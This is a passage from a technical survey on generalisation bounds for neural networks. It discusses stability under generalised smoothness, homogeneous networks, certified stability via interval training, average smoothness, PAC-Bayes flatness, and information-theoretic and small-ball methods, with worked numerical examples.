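‖∇²f(w)‖ ≤ β₀ + β₁ ‖∇f(w)‖.

The exponential function satisfies this with β₀ = 0 and β₁ = 1, although it is not smooth on the whole line. The self-bounding property survives in a modified form. Let g be the gradient norm at w and M = β₀ + 2β₁g. Within a distance g/M of w, the gradient norm cannot exceed 2g, so the loss is M-smooth there. The usual gradient step has length g/M and stays inside this ball, which gives

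g² ≤ 2(β₀ + 2β₁g) f(w)

for a loss that is non-negative everywhere. With β₀ = β₁ = 1 and a loss of 0.01, the gradient norm is at most 0.16, compared with 0.14 for a 1-smooth loss.

This handles the size of the updates, but a stability proof also has to show that shared steps don't separate the runs. That requires a limit on the curvature between them, and generalised smoothness provides one only if the gradients stay moderate throughout both runs. Generalised smoothness also fails for the two-layer network above. Wherever uv = 1, the loss and its gradient are zero, but the largest curvature is 2(u² + v²). At u = 100 and v = 0.01, this is about 20,000, and it grows without limit further along the curve, so no β₀ and β₁ satisfy the condition everywhere on it.

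### Homogeneous networks

The two-layer example fails because of rescaling the layers, and large weights cause much of the trouble in deeper networks too. In *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) remove the overall scale of the weights from the analysis. A network is p-homogeneous if multiplying all its weights w by c > 0 multiplies its output by c^p. A ReLU network with p layers and no bias terms is an example, and normalised layers can be added without changing p. The sign of the output depends only on the direction w/‖w‖, so Ma, Sui and colleagues measure both the loss and the stability of the algorithm on the unit sphere.

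A step of size η at w corresponds to an effective step of size η‖w‖^(p−2) on the sphere. For p = 3, the analysis uses a loss that makes the weights shrink during training, so the effective steps can fall like 1/t, as non-convex stability proofs require, while the actual steps fall only like 1/√t. In the paper's experiment with a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, steps that fell like 1/√t gave faster training and better accuracy than 1/t steps.

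Their main theorem still assumes that the loss is Lipschitz on the sphere. It relaxes smoothness to approximate smoothness, which requires the gradient to stay within some γ of the gradient of a β-smooth function. The bound on the expected gap is of order T^(m/(m+1))/n when γ is of order 1/n or less, where

m = (4c/σ²)(B + β/p).

Here B is the largest loss on the sphere, σ² is the lowest population loss there, and c is a constant of at least 1 that depends on the step sizes. σ² is positive because of label noise.

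Ma and colleagues emphasise that the gap can vanish even when training uses every example several times, as long as T grows more slowly than n^(1+1/m). The number of passes must therefore grow more slowly than n^(1/m). In a small three-homogeneous example from their paper, B is 2.8, σ² is 1 and β is 17, so m is at least 34. The limit is then about n^0.03, which is 1.3 for 10,000 examples and 1.8 for a billion. B can't be smaller than σ², so m is always above 4 and the exponent 1/m is always below 1/4.

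Approximate smoothness also restricts the loss when training takes several passes over the data, because γ must then approach zero as n grows. The main theorem uses the loss max(0, −yΦ), where Φ is the network's output and y the label. At Φ = 0, the gradient of this loss jumps by ‖∇Φ‖. The gradient of a smooth function cannot jump, so γ is at least half of ‖∇Φ‖ at such points. The multi-pass guarantee therefore excludes this loss unless the network becomes flat near its decision boundary, although squaring the loss removes the jump.

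In a later section, Ma and colleagues drop the Lipschitz assumption by adapting on-average model stability to the sphere. They instead require exact smoothness, which rules out ordinary ReLU units but allows squared ReLU units. The number of passes can then grow slightly faster, up to about n^0.04 in the example above. A smooth bounded loss on a sphere already has bounded slope, so this version removes L from the formula but does not extend the result to networks with unbounded slopes.

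These bounds concern the loss of the normalised network. A small value of max(0, −yΦ) doesn't imply few errors, because a wrong prediction adds almost nothing to the loss if Φ is close to zero.

### Computing the stability of a training run

The bounds of Lei and Ying, Nikolakakis and colleagues, Schliserman and Koren, Ma and colleagues and the momentum paper limit a gap averaged over training sets, so as stated they do not guarantee a small gap on any particular training set. If the expected population loss is 0.0022, as in the one-pass example, Markov's inequality (which limits how often a non-negative number can far exceed its mean) shows only that the loss is below 0.044 for at least 95% of training sets. Uniform stability can give much stronger high-probability bounds, so replacing it with an average can weaken the guarantee. Lei and Ying report that their analysis extends to high-probability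 bounds, but their main theorems hold in expectation.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker avoid assumptions about slope, smoothness and convexity by computing the stability of a particular training run. Their method uses Abstract Gradient Training, which stores an interval for every weight instead of a single number. After each training step, the intervals contain every value the weights could have reached if someone had replaced up to k training examples with arbitrary others. Passing a test example through the network with these intervals gives a range that must contain its loss. The replacements could not have changed the loss by more than the width of that range.

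A certificate for one training set does not by itself limit the expected gap, since other training sets might be less stable. The method therefore also considers training sets that differ from the observed one in k examples, and gives them less weight as k grows. Let U_k limit the effect of one further replacement on any training set within k replacements of the observed one. With the default weighting, with probability at least 95% over the observed training set,

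expected gap ≤ 3.9 · max over k of U_k · e^(−k/√n).

With 10,000 examples, training sets that differ in 500 places still have a weight of e^(−5), or 0.7%. If the certificate covers at most 500 differences and uses the full range M of the loss for anything larger, the bound cannot fall below 0.026M. If U_k instead grows in proportion to (k + 1)/n, the bound falls like 1/√n.

Finding M requires finite intervals that cover the result of training on any data set. The method checks that the intervals are finite instead of assuming it, and gradient clipping helps to keep them finite. In one experiment on half-moons, a synthetic data set with two input coordinates, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker trained a network with 16 hidden units for 200 steps, with a learning rate of 0.05 and gradients clipped at 0.1. No weight could then move by more than 200 · 0.05 · 0.1 = 1. Clipping and the interval calculation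 thus take over the first and second roles of L, respectively.

They tested the method on half-moons, on separating odd from even digits in MNIST, on separating animals from other objects in ImageNet, and on detecting hate speech in tweets. For the tweets, they trained only a classification head, a small classifier applied to the output of a language model such as Gemma-4-E2B or Llama-3.2-1B. Their bounds were orders of magnitude smaller than other bounds with a valid proof, and competitive with numerical estimates that have no such proof. One of those estimates repeatedly fell below the true gap on half-moons.

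The intervals are always valid, but they can be much wider than the set of weights that training could reach. They widened with depth and the number of training steps, and smaller clipping thresholds narrowed them. A change in training that lowers the bound may therefore make the intervals easier to compute without improving generalisation. The experiments used small networks or small classifiers on top of fixed features, so they don't show that the method can certify the training of a whole language model.

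The 95% guarantee still concerns the expected gap. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also derive a bound for the gap on the observed training set, but its main term is

q · (1 + √(2n log(1/δ))),

where q is the largest certified range of the loss on any one example, across models trained on every possible data set. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the factor after q is about 246. The bound is below 1 only if q is below about 0.004, which would mean that replacing the entire training set hardly changes the loss on any example. An algorithm with that property would have learned almost nothing from its data.

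## Can a typical slope stand in for the worst-case slope?

Take a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 between x = 0 and x = γ, and equals 0 from there on. With γ = 0.001, its Lipschitz constant is 1,000, although the function is flat on 99.9% of the interval. Ashlagi, Gottlieb and Kontorovich (2020), in *Functions with average smoothness*, use this example to argue for an average in place of the maximum. They define the local slope at x as the slope of the steepest straight line from that point of the graph to any other:

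Λ(x) = sup |f(x) − f(x′)| / |x − x′|, with the supremum over all x′ ≠ x.

The largest local slope is the Lipschitz constant. In the example, the local slope Λ(x) is 1/γ between 0 and γ. Beyond γ it is 1/x, because the steepest line from x leads back to the peak at 0. If inputs are uniformly distributed over the interval, the average local slope is γ · (1/γ) plus the integral of 1/x from γ to 1, which equals 1 + ln(1/γ).

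| γ | Largest slope | Average local slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 7.9 |

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, still relates the generalisation gap to the largest Lipschitz constant in the hypothesis class. For regression in a few dimensions, an average slope can replace that constant with little loss, but in high dimensions the resulting bound is about as loose as the original. For neural networks, the averages that people can compute use slopes at the training points. Bounds based on these averages need a further argument, because a network can be flat at every training point and steep in between.

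### Average smoothness

In general, the inputs come from a space with a distance ρ, and the average slope is the expected value of Λ(X) for a random input X.

Simpler averages, such as the average slope between two random inputs, do not work. A function that equals 1 at finitely many points and 0 everywhere else would score zero, because two random inputs almost surely miss those points. Yet functions of this kind can fit any 0-1 labels on a training set. Ashlagi and colleagues give this counterexample to explain why their definition compares x with every other point.

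The theory also uses a less demanding average, the weak mean, which is the largest value of t · P(Λ(X) ≥ t) over all t > 0. By Markov's inequality, it never exceeds the ordinary average. For a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, the local slope is 1/|x − 1/2|. Its ordinary average is infinite, but its weak mean is 2, so the theory covers some discontinuous functions. For a function with m evenly spaced spikes of height 1, the weak mean is 2m, so it grows with the number of points the function memorises.

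A generalisation proof needs a finite list of functions that approximates the whole class. *Near-optimal learning with average Hölder smoothness* (Hanneke, Kontorovich and Kornowski, 2023) builds one from cells of width r. If some point in a cell has local slope Λ, every value in the cell lies within Λr of the value at that point. Let L be the weak mean. The cells whose smallest local slope is roughly L/s have a total probability of at most about s, and the function varies by roughly Lr/s inside each one. Replacing the function with a constant on each of these cells therefore adds about s · Lr/s = Lr to the average error, whatever s is.

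For an accuracy of ε, about log(1/ε) doublings of s cover all the cells that matter, so cells of width about ε/(L log(1/ε)) are small enough. For L-Lipschitz functions, the corresponding width is ε/L. Ashlagi and colleagues had used a single cut-off between steep and flat points, which required a width of order ε³/L for a root mean square error of ε.

The learner doesn't know the data distribution, so it cannot tell which functions belong to the class. Two functions can also be close on average but far apart at the training points. Ashlagi and colleagues dealt with this by smoothing out small irregularities first, but their bound shrinks only like √L · n^(−1/(8d)) in d dimensions. Even without its constant, this is 0.75 for L = 1, d = 4 and 10,000 examples. Hanneke and colleagues instead bracket each function between two functions from a finite list, one below it and one above. The law of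 large numbers controls the training averages of the functions on the list, and therefore those of the functions between them.

Suppose that some function in the class fits every label exactly. With high probability, every function in the class then satisfies

expected absolute error ≤ 1.01 · (training error) + order L^(d/(d+1)) · n^(−1/(d+1)),

up to logarithms and a constant that grows exponentially with d.

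We can compare this with the Lipschitz bound of order L · n^(−1/d) by extending the opening example to four coordinates and letting the function depend only on the first. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 10¹⁶ examples with the Lipschitz constant of 1,000, about 390 million with the average slope of 7.9, and 100,000 with the weak mean of 1.

If the average slope is no smaller than the Lipschitz constant, the new bound is worse, because n^(−1/(d+1)) falls more slowly than n^(−1/d). Hanneke and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the slower rate. They put probability of about 1 − ε on one isolated point and spread the rest over a grid with spacing ε/L, where each grid point has a random label of 0 or 1. The local slope on the grid is about L/ε, so the average is about L. The learner has to see most of the grid points to predict well, but only a fraction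 ε of its examples land on the grid.

Bounding the average slope instead of the worst-case slope does not remove the difficulty of learning in high dimensions. *Margin in Abstract Spaces* (2026) points out that the full Lipschitz class is hard to learn even in standard infinite-dimensional spaces, because no finite number of small balls covers a bounded region there. Every L-Lipschitz function has an average slope of at most L, so the class of functions that meet this average bound contains the Lipschitz class and is at least as hard to learn.

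These theorems hold for any data distribution on a space that finitely many balls of any given radius can cover. One can also estimate the average slope of a function f from the sample, as

(1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)| / ρ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Hanneke and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this estimate is at most 4 log²(4n/δ) times the true average, plus a small term. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the factor is about 740. In the opening example, the bound would be about 5,800, which is worse than the Lipschitz constant of 1,000.

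Their learning algorithm discards the small share of training points with the steepest slopes and keeps a well-spaced subset of the rest. For a new input x, it finds the two kept points u and v that maximise (f(v) − f(u))/(ρ(x, u) + ρ(x, v)) and interpolates between their values. The resulting function has an average slope over the whole distribution of at most five times the estimate from the sample. With n training examples, a single prediction takes on the order of n² operations, or about 100 million for 10,000 examples. The paper has no experiments.

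With noisy labels, the excess error is of order L^(d/(d+2)) · n^(−1/(d+2)), but the 2023 algorithm for this case is not efficient. Hanneke, Kontorovich and Kornowski later found an efficient one in *Efficient Agnostic Learning with Average Smoothness* (2023).

*On k-nearest-neighbor regression in metric spaces* (2026) uses a different distribution-dependent condition. Let m(x) be the expected target at x, and let p be the probability of the ball around x that just reaches x′. The condition limits |m(x) − m(x′)| to at most h(p), for some function h. In a region with little data, p is small, so m must be nearly constant there. Average smoothness, by contrast, allows steep slopes where data are rare.

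In return, the inputs can be unbounded. The k nearest neighbours of any new input lie in a ball of probability about k/n, so averaging their targets gives a squared bias of at most about h(k/n)² and a variance of order 1/k. If h(u) is proportional to u^(1/d), the best k is of order n^(2/(d+2)) and the squared error is of order n^(−2/(d+2)). For d = 4 and n = 10,000, this rate is about 0.046, ignoring constant factors.

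### Probabilistic Lipschitzness

Urner and Ben-David proposed probabilistic Lipschitzness in 2013 for classification problems in which the input determines the label. *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes* (2025) gives a recent version of the definition. For 0-1 labels, let ψ(L) be the probability that a random input lies within 1/L of inputs with a different label, ignoring sets of inputs that have probability zero. A Lipschitz condition would require ψ(L) to be zero for some L, whereas probabilistic Lipschitzness requires only that it fall towards zero at a given rate as L grows.

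Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the label changes at 1/2. Then ψ(L) = 2/L, which is 2% at L = 100. If no inputs fall between 0.45 and 0.55, ψ(L) is zero for all L ≥ 10.

Probabilistic Lipschitzness is closely related to average smoothness. With 0-1 labels, the local slope at x is 1 divided by the distance to the nearest differently labelled point. ψ(L) is therefore the probability that the local slope exceeds L, and the weak mean is the supremum of L · ψ(L). Ashlagi and colleagues emphasise that probabilistic Lipschitzness is an assumption about the unknown distribution, whereas their learner can calculate an average slope from its sample. Average smoothness also covers real-valued functions and noisy labels.

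The consequence for sample size is easiest to see with the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example. Let the inputs lie in the d-dimensional unit cube, measure distance by the largest coordinate difference, and cut the cube into cells of side r. The classifier can be wrong about x only if x has a differently labelled point within r, or if its cell contains no training example. A cell of probability p stays empty with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and p(1 − p)ⁿ is at most 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. Adding this up over the cells gives

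expected error ≤ ψ(1/r) + 1/(e · n · r^d).

For d = 2, with 10,000 examples and labels that depend only on the first coordinate, cells of side 1/30 give a bound of 10% when ψ(L) = 2/L. With the gap between 0.45 and 0.55, cells of side 1/10 give a bound of 0.4%. The bound falls like 1/n with the gap, but only like n^(−1/(d+1)) without it, as under average smoothness.

Noise-free labels don't guarantee such fast rates. In *The Sample Complexity of Agnostic Learning Under Deterministic Labels*, Ben-David and Urner compare hypothesis classes of the same VC dimension d when each input has a fixed label but the best hypothesis may still make errors. Some classes need only about d/ε examples to reach an excess error of ε, while others need on the order of d/ε².

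The 2025 paper proves that its learning paradigm can benefit from a favourable ψ even when the learner doesn't know how fast ψ falls. It also extends the definition to noisy labels by replacing the label with η(x), the probability that the label equals 1.

*Shoring Up the Foundations* (2022), which combines model embeddings with noisy labels, estimates a quantity related to the condition on several real data sets. It measures how often points close to a given point in embedding space have a different label. This gives an upper bound on the change in η, but label noise can make the bound very loose. If every label is a fair coin flip, η is 0.5 everywhere and its slope is zero, but neighbouring labels still disagree half the time.

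### Slopes at the training points

For a neural network, finding the steepest line from x to any other point would require a search over the whole input space. The derivative at x is much easier to compute. Dherin and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, define the geometric complexity of a network f as

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²,

where ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖² is the sum of the squared derivatives of all the logits with respect to all the input coordinates. For a linear model, geometric complexity is the sum of the squared weights. With k logits, d input coordinates and a Lipschitz constant of L, it is at most min(k, d) · L². Unlike L, it is easy to calculate exactly for a given network and data set.

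The opening example shows the risk of relying on geometric complexity measured at the training points. With γ = 0.001, the squared slope averages 1,000 over the interval. But 100 random training points have a 90% chance of all missing the steep part, in which case the measured geometric complexity is zero.

The problem is worse when the function is learned, because it can depend on where the training points are. A function with a flat-topped bump around each training point can fit any labels with a geometric complexity of zero and still be wrong almost everywhere else. A small measured slope therefore supports a generalisation bound only if there is also a proof that the slope is small on new data. Measuring the slopes on held-out inputs would avoid this problem for one network, but held-out labelled examples would estimate the loss directly.

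*A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity* (2024) distinguishes empirical geometric complexity, averaged over the data set, from theoretical geometric complexity, averaged over the data distribution. Its bound also includes the margin, because rescaling the logits changes geometric complexity but not the predictions. The paper suggests that this bound should be tighter than the spectral-norm bound of Bartlett and colleagues, but leaves a detailed comparison to later work.

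The evidence that geometric complexity is relevant is mostly empirical. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) cites studies in which geometric complexity correlates strongly with generalisation in deep networks, and others that propose penalising it during training. Computing the theoretical version requires integrating over the whole input space, which is intractable for deep networks, so these methods average over the training points.

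Ordinary training may already keep geometric complexity low. If a network has one output and is roughly linear near x, random noise of variance σ² in each input coordinate raises the expected squared error at x by about σ² times the squared slope. For example, the increase is 0.04 when σ = 0.1 and the squared slope is 4. Training with noisy inputs therefore favours flatter functions. *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* (2021) suggests that label noise and the optimiser have a similar effect, which may increase with depth. If so, geometric complexity would be consistent with Jiang and colleagues' finding that deeper networks had smaller generalisation gaps.

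### Turning a measured slope into a guarantee

Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, modify the loss so that steep points count as errors. In a simplified version with a single slope, let ℓ be a loss between 0 and 1 that is 1-Lipschitz in the prediction, and let J(x) be the slope of the network at x. For a threshold κ, let g be 1 when J is at most κ, fall linearly to 0 as J rises to 2κ, and stay at 0 after that. The augmented loss is

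1 − (1 − ℓ) · g(J).

The augmented loss is never smaller than ℓ, so an upper bound on its population average also bounds the population average of ℓ. If the slope is at most κ at every training point, the two losses have the same training average.

The augmented loss is also Lipschitz in the input. It equals 1 wherever J exceeds 2κ. Elsewhere, the network's slope is at most 2κ and g's slope is at most τ/κ, where τ is the Lipschitz constant of J. The augmented loss therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2κ + τ/κ. With κ = 10 and τ = 100, this bound is 30, however steep the network becomes far from the data.

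Wei and Ma augment a deep network's loss with a product of factors for the Jacobians between the layers. This lets the slopes measured at the data replace the much larger product of spectral norms. Their lemma assumes that each layer's derivative is Lipschitz, which is false for a ReLU layer because its derivative jumps at zero.

### Noise in the weights and flat minima

PAC-Bayes bounds use a different kind of local slope, the sensitivity of the loss to noise in the weights. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the trained weights w, and the reference distribution has the same spread around the initial weights w₀, then the KL divergence D between the two distributions is ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²). Apart from a small logarithmic term, the noisy network's generalisation gap is at most √(D/(2n)), where n is the number of training examples.

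For a distance of 10 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.05/σ. If the network tolerates noise of σ = 0.2, the bound is 0.25. A worst-case analysis using spectral norms might guarantee that tolerance only at σ = 0.001, which would give a bound of 50.

This bound applies to the noisy network. To extend it to the original network, a proof must also show that noise hardly changes the network's predictions on new data. *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) shows how resilience to noise on the training data can carry over to new data, and derives a bound for ReLU networks that does not contain the product of spectral norms.

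ReLU units remain a problem because, when a unit's input is close to zero, a tiny change in the weights can switch it on or off. The slope at a training point then holds only in a very small neighbourhood. Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the remaining drawback of their bound to the conditions they chose for ReLU networks, not to the general framework.

The link between PAC-Bayes bounds and flat minima works in both directions. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) explains that a small bound requires a low average loss under noise and a small divergence. If the reference distribution is spread out, the trained distribution must be too. The loss must therefore be low throughout a region around the trained weights, which is what "flat minimum" means.

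*Flatness and Generalization* (2026) contrasts these bounds with an approach based on the step size of gradient descent. A step of size η near a minimum with curvature a multiplies the distance to the minimum by |1 − ηa|. The algorithm can therefore settle there only if a is at most 2/η, which rules out sharp minima when the steps are large.

The two-layer loss (uv − 1)² from the stability section shows how this could help. Its curvature is 2(u² + v²) wherever uv = 1, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 can settle only where u² + v² is at most 10. Flatness therefore keeps the weights small. But u = v = 1 and u = 100, v = 0.01 define the same function, even though the loss is far sharper at the second point. Flatness in the weights therefore depends partly on how a network represents a function.

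The experimental results are mixed. *Flatness and Generalization* cites work that found a strong correlation between flatness and generalisation in most cases, but sharpness was among the measures that failed the stricter test in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*.

### Expected gradients in PAC-Bayes bounds

Averages over the whole data distribution avoid the question of whether a measured slope generalises. *On the generalization of bayesian deep nets for multi-class classification* (2020) puts such an average into a PAC-Bayes bound. For a reference distribution p and a number λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution q over the weights satisfies

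average population loss ≤ average training loss + (C + KL(q, p) + log(1/δ))/λ,

where KL(q, p) is the divergence and

C = log E exp(λ(F(w) − F_S(w))),

with the expectation over both the training set and weights w from p. If the examples are standard Gaussian vectors z and the loss is L-Lipschitz in z, C is at most λ²L²/(2n).

The 2020 paper replaces L² with an average by using the log-Sobolev inequality, which limits how much a function of Gaussian variables can fluctuate in terms of its expected squared gradient. For a fixed w, write f for the loss and M(α) = E exp(−αf). Applied to exp(−αf/2), the inequality gives

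αM′(α) − M(α) log M(α) ≤ (α²/2) · E[‖∇f‖² exp(−αf)],

where the gradient is with respect to the example. Dividing by α²M(α) turns the left side into the derivative of log M(α)/α. Integrating from 0 to λ/n then bounds the contribution of this w to C. If λ/n is small and the average loss is moderate, the result is close to λ²/(2n) times the expected squared gradient.

Suppose the loss has a slope of 10 on 1% of the examples and 0.1 on the rest. The largest squared slope is 100, but the average squared slope is about 1. With 10,000 examples and λ = 100, C adds 0.5 to the bound under the Lipschitz assumption, which uses the largest value, and 0.005 with the average.

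The average over networks is more sensitive to large gradients, because C contains the expectation of an exponential. If 1% of the networks from the reference distribution have an expected squared gradient of 1,000, this estimate of C is at least 500 − log(100), or about 495. This adds almost 5 to the bound, making the bound vacuous. The result therefore depends heavily on the reference distribution. The paper's experiments examine how the gradient norm changes with the network's depth and the variance of that distribution.

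Estimating the expected gradient is easier here than for a trained network. Weights drawn from p don't depend on the training set, so their gradients at the training points give an unbiased estimate of the population average. But a few very steep networks can still dominate C, and the networks drawn may not include them.

The log-Sobolev inequality is also an assumption about the data. *Concentration inequalities for leave-one-out cross validation* (2022) uses it to show that a fitted loss cannot fluctuate much if its gradient with respect to the data is small. The inequality's constant is the same for a training set of independent examples as for one example, so it doesn't grow with n. The inequality also implies a Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of a function by a constant times its expected squared gradient.

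Neither inequality holds for data in separate clusters. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the intervals from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1, and a function is 0 on the left interval and 1 on the right. Its gradient is zero at every possible input, but its variance is 1/4, so no finite constant works. A classifier whose classes form well-separated clusters could behave the same way. The average local slope of Ashlagi and colleagues does reflect the jump, and is about 2.7 in this example, because their definition compares each input with those in the other cluster as well as with its immediate neighbours.

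## Can conditions on the tails of the loss do the same work?

If a loss is Lipschitz in the example and the examples lie in a bounded region, the loss cannot be small on most examples and enormous on a few. Some proofs use the Lipschitz condition only to rule this out. In those proofs, we can instead assume that very large losses are rare enough, which also covers unbounded data such as regression targets with Gaussian noise. But such tail conditions do not limit how strongly the learned parameters depend on the training set. A proof has to limit that dependence in another way, which often involves the Lipschitz constant again.

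### Sub-Gaussian losses and mutual information

A random variable U is σ-sub-Gaussian if, for every number λ,

log E exp(λ(U − E U)) ≤ λ²σ²/2.

A Gaussian with standard deviation σ satisfies the sub-Gaussian bound with equality. A loss with values between a and b satisfies it with σ = (b − a)/2, and some unbounded losses satisfy it too. For instance, if z is a standard Gaussian, the absolute loss |w − z| is 1-sub-Gaussian for every w.

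Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, combined this condition with the mutual information I(S; W) between the training set S and the learned parameters W. This is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of S and W and the distribution of an independent pair S̄ and W̄ with the same individual distributions. It is zero if the algorithm ignores its data. For any function g, a standard formula for the KL divergence gives

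I(S; W) ≥ E g(S, W) − log E exp(g(S̄, W̄)).

Let g be λ times the generalisation gap. For the independent pair, the gap has mean zero at every w. It is also σ/√n-sub-Gaussian, because it averages n independent losses. The last term is therefore at most λ²σ²/(2n), so

expected gap ≤ I(S; W)/λ + λσ²/(2n).

The best choice of λ gives

expected gap ≤ √(2σ² I(S; W)/n).

If an algorithm picks one of 1,000 hypotheses using 10,000 examples, the mutual information is at most log 1,000, or about 6.9. The bound is then 0.019 for a loss between 0 and 1, and 0.037 for an unbounded loss with σ = 1.

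The guarantee is weaker for a single training set. For a loss between 0 and 1, Xu and Raginsky's theorem requires about 28,000 examples to keep the gap below 0.1 with probability 95%, because it divides the information by the failure probability. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each of the 1,000 hypotheses requires only about 530 examples.

Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, extended the argument to losses with heavier tails. They replace λ²σ²/2 with any suitable convex function ψ(λ) that bounds the cumulant generating function, which is the left-hand side of the sub-Gaussian condition. They also replace I(S; W) with the information that W carries about each example separately:

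expected gap ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ inf (I(W; zᵢ) + ψ(λ))/λ, with the infimum over λ > 0.

For this direction of the gap, ψ only has to control how far the loss can fall below its mean, and a non-negative loss can fall below its mean by at most the mean itself. Let U be the loss of W̄ on an independent example. Since e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0, we can take ψ(λ) = λ²E[U²]/2. A finite second moment is therefore enough for an upper bound on the expected gap, with E[U²] in place of σ². This moment can still be very large. In the regression example that no algorithm can learn, it is about 8 · 10¹⁵ for least squares with 1,000 examples.

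Even with light tails, the bound of Bu and colleagues can shrink too slowly as the number of examples, n, grows. Suppose an algorithm estimates the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1 by averaging 10,000 examples, and the loss is the squared error. The expected generalisation gap is exactly 2/n = 0.0002, but the bound is 0.014 because it shrinks only as 1/√n.

Wu, Manton and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors*, trace the discrepancy to noise that affects every w alike. They subtract the loss of the best parameters w* from the loss of W. This doesn't change the expected gap, because w* is fixed and so its expected gap is zero. But the difference fluctuates much less than the loss itself, with a σ² of about 8/n in this example, so the bound falls to 0.00028.

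### When the parameters reveal the training set

The mutual information I(S; W) can be infinite. This can happen when the data are continuous and the algorithm returns the unique minimiser of the training loss, because W is then a deterministic function of S and its digits can carry unlimited information. For example, I(S; W) is infinite when W is the average of Gaussian examples, although the mutual information between W and each single example is finite.

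Xu and Raginsky make the information finite by rounding the parameters to a finite list of vectors. For 100 parameters with a norm of at most 1, 10,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the information is at most 760 and the bound is 0.19. This nearly equals the earlier covering bound for the same numbers. As in the covering argument, extending the bound to the unrounded parameters requires a Lipschitz condition.

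Another remedy is to add noise. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics adds Gaussian noise to every step of stochastic gradient descent. If every gradient has norm at most L, no single example can shift a step by much more than the noise does, which limits the information that the learned parameters carry about the training data. With L = 1, step sizes of 1/t and noise variance equal to the step size, one pass over 10,000 examples gives a bound of 0.016 for a loss between 0 and 1. Using the information about single examples instead reduces the bound to 0.010. But Bu and colleagues note that the noise variance is often smaller than the step size by a factor of order n, and the bound then doesn't shrink as n grows.

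Steinke and Zakynthinou suggested a different measure, the conditional mutual information. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) explain in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* that it depends on whether someone could identify the training data from the learned parameters W. For each of n pairs of examples, a coin flip decides which example goes into the training set. The conditional mutual information, I, is the information that W carries about the coin flips when the pairs are known. It cannot exceed n log 2, even for a deterministic algorithm. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected generalisation gap is at most √(2I/n).

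If W reveals every coin, this bound is √(2 log 2), or about 1.18, which is vacuous. Gradient descent can reveal every coin on a convex problem and still generalise well. Let the examples be random vectors of length 1 in a million dimensions, and let the loss be (1 − ⟨w, z⟩)/2 with ‖w‖ ≤ 1. If full-batch gradient descent starts at zero and uses 10,000 examples, with step sizes that add up to 100, it returns 50 times the average training example, a vector of length about 0.5.

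The inner product of this vector with a training example is about 0.005, while with a new example it is zero on average. Both have a standard deviation of about 0.0005, so the larger inner product in each pair almost always belongs to the training example. Yet the expected gap is only 0.0025, and the stability argument of Hardt and colleagues bounds it by 0.005.

A tail condition helps in this example. With Gaussian examples of the same scale, the bound of Bu and colleagues would also be about 0.0025, because the loss of a fixed w hardly varies between examples. This advantage is fragile, because adding noise to the loss, independent of w and with σ = 0.1, would raise the bound to about 1 without changing the gap. Subtracting the loss of w* would remove the noise. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues present a counterexample in which most bounds based on relative entropy (KL divergence) fail,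 while uniform stability succeeds.

### Mendelson's small-ball method

Squared loss with unbounded data is difficult for local Rademacher analysis. *Local Rademacher complexities*, by Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, gives a standard theorem for this type of analysis. Let f* be the best predictor in a convex class, and let the distance between two predictors be their root mean square difference on new inputs. Let r be the smallest radius at which the functions within r of f* have a Rademacher complexity of at most a constant times r². The theorem shows that, with high probability, the minimiser of the training loss is within about r of f*, apart from a small term that depends on the failure probability.

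This theorem assumes that predictions and targets lie between −1 and 1. Squared loss then has Lipschitz constant 4, so the contraction inequality applies. The bounds also keep the largest deviation between training and population averages close to its expected value. *Learning without Concentration for General Loss Functions* (Mendelson, 2014) describes both assumptions as technical in origin. They exclude even linear regression with Gaussian noise.

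Mendelson's companion paper, *Learning without Concentration* (2014), avoids both for squared loss. Write ξ = y − f*(x) for the noise. The training loss of f minus the training loss of f* is

(1/n) Σᵢ (f − f*)²(xᵢ) − (2/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ(f − f*)(xᵢ).

Suppose that, for every f further than r from f*, two conditions hold:

- The first average is at least ½‖f − f*‖².
- The average of ξᵢ(f − f*)(xᵢ) exceeds its expected value by less than ¼‖f − f*‖².

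In a convex class, that expected value is never positive. The difference in training loss is then positive, so f cannot be the minimiser, and the minimiser must lie within r of f*.

The first condition is only a lower bound, so unusually large values of (f − f*)² can only help to satisfy it. Mendelson gives the example of a variable whose absolute value is 2√n with probability 1/n² and 1 otherwise. Its mean square is close to 1. A sample of size n contains the large value with probability about 1/n, and the sample's average square is then about 5. An upper bound on the average therefore fails too often for the classical method, but the average never falls below 1.

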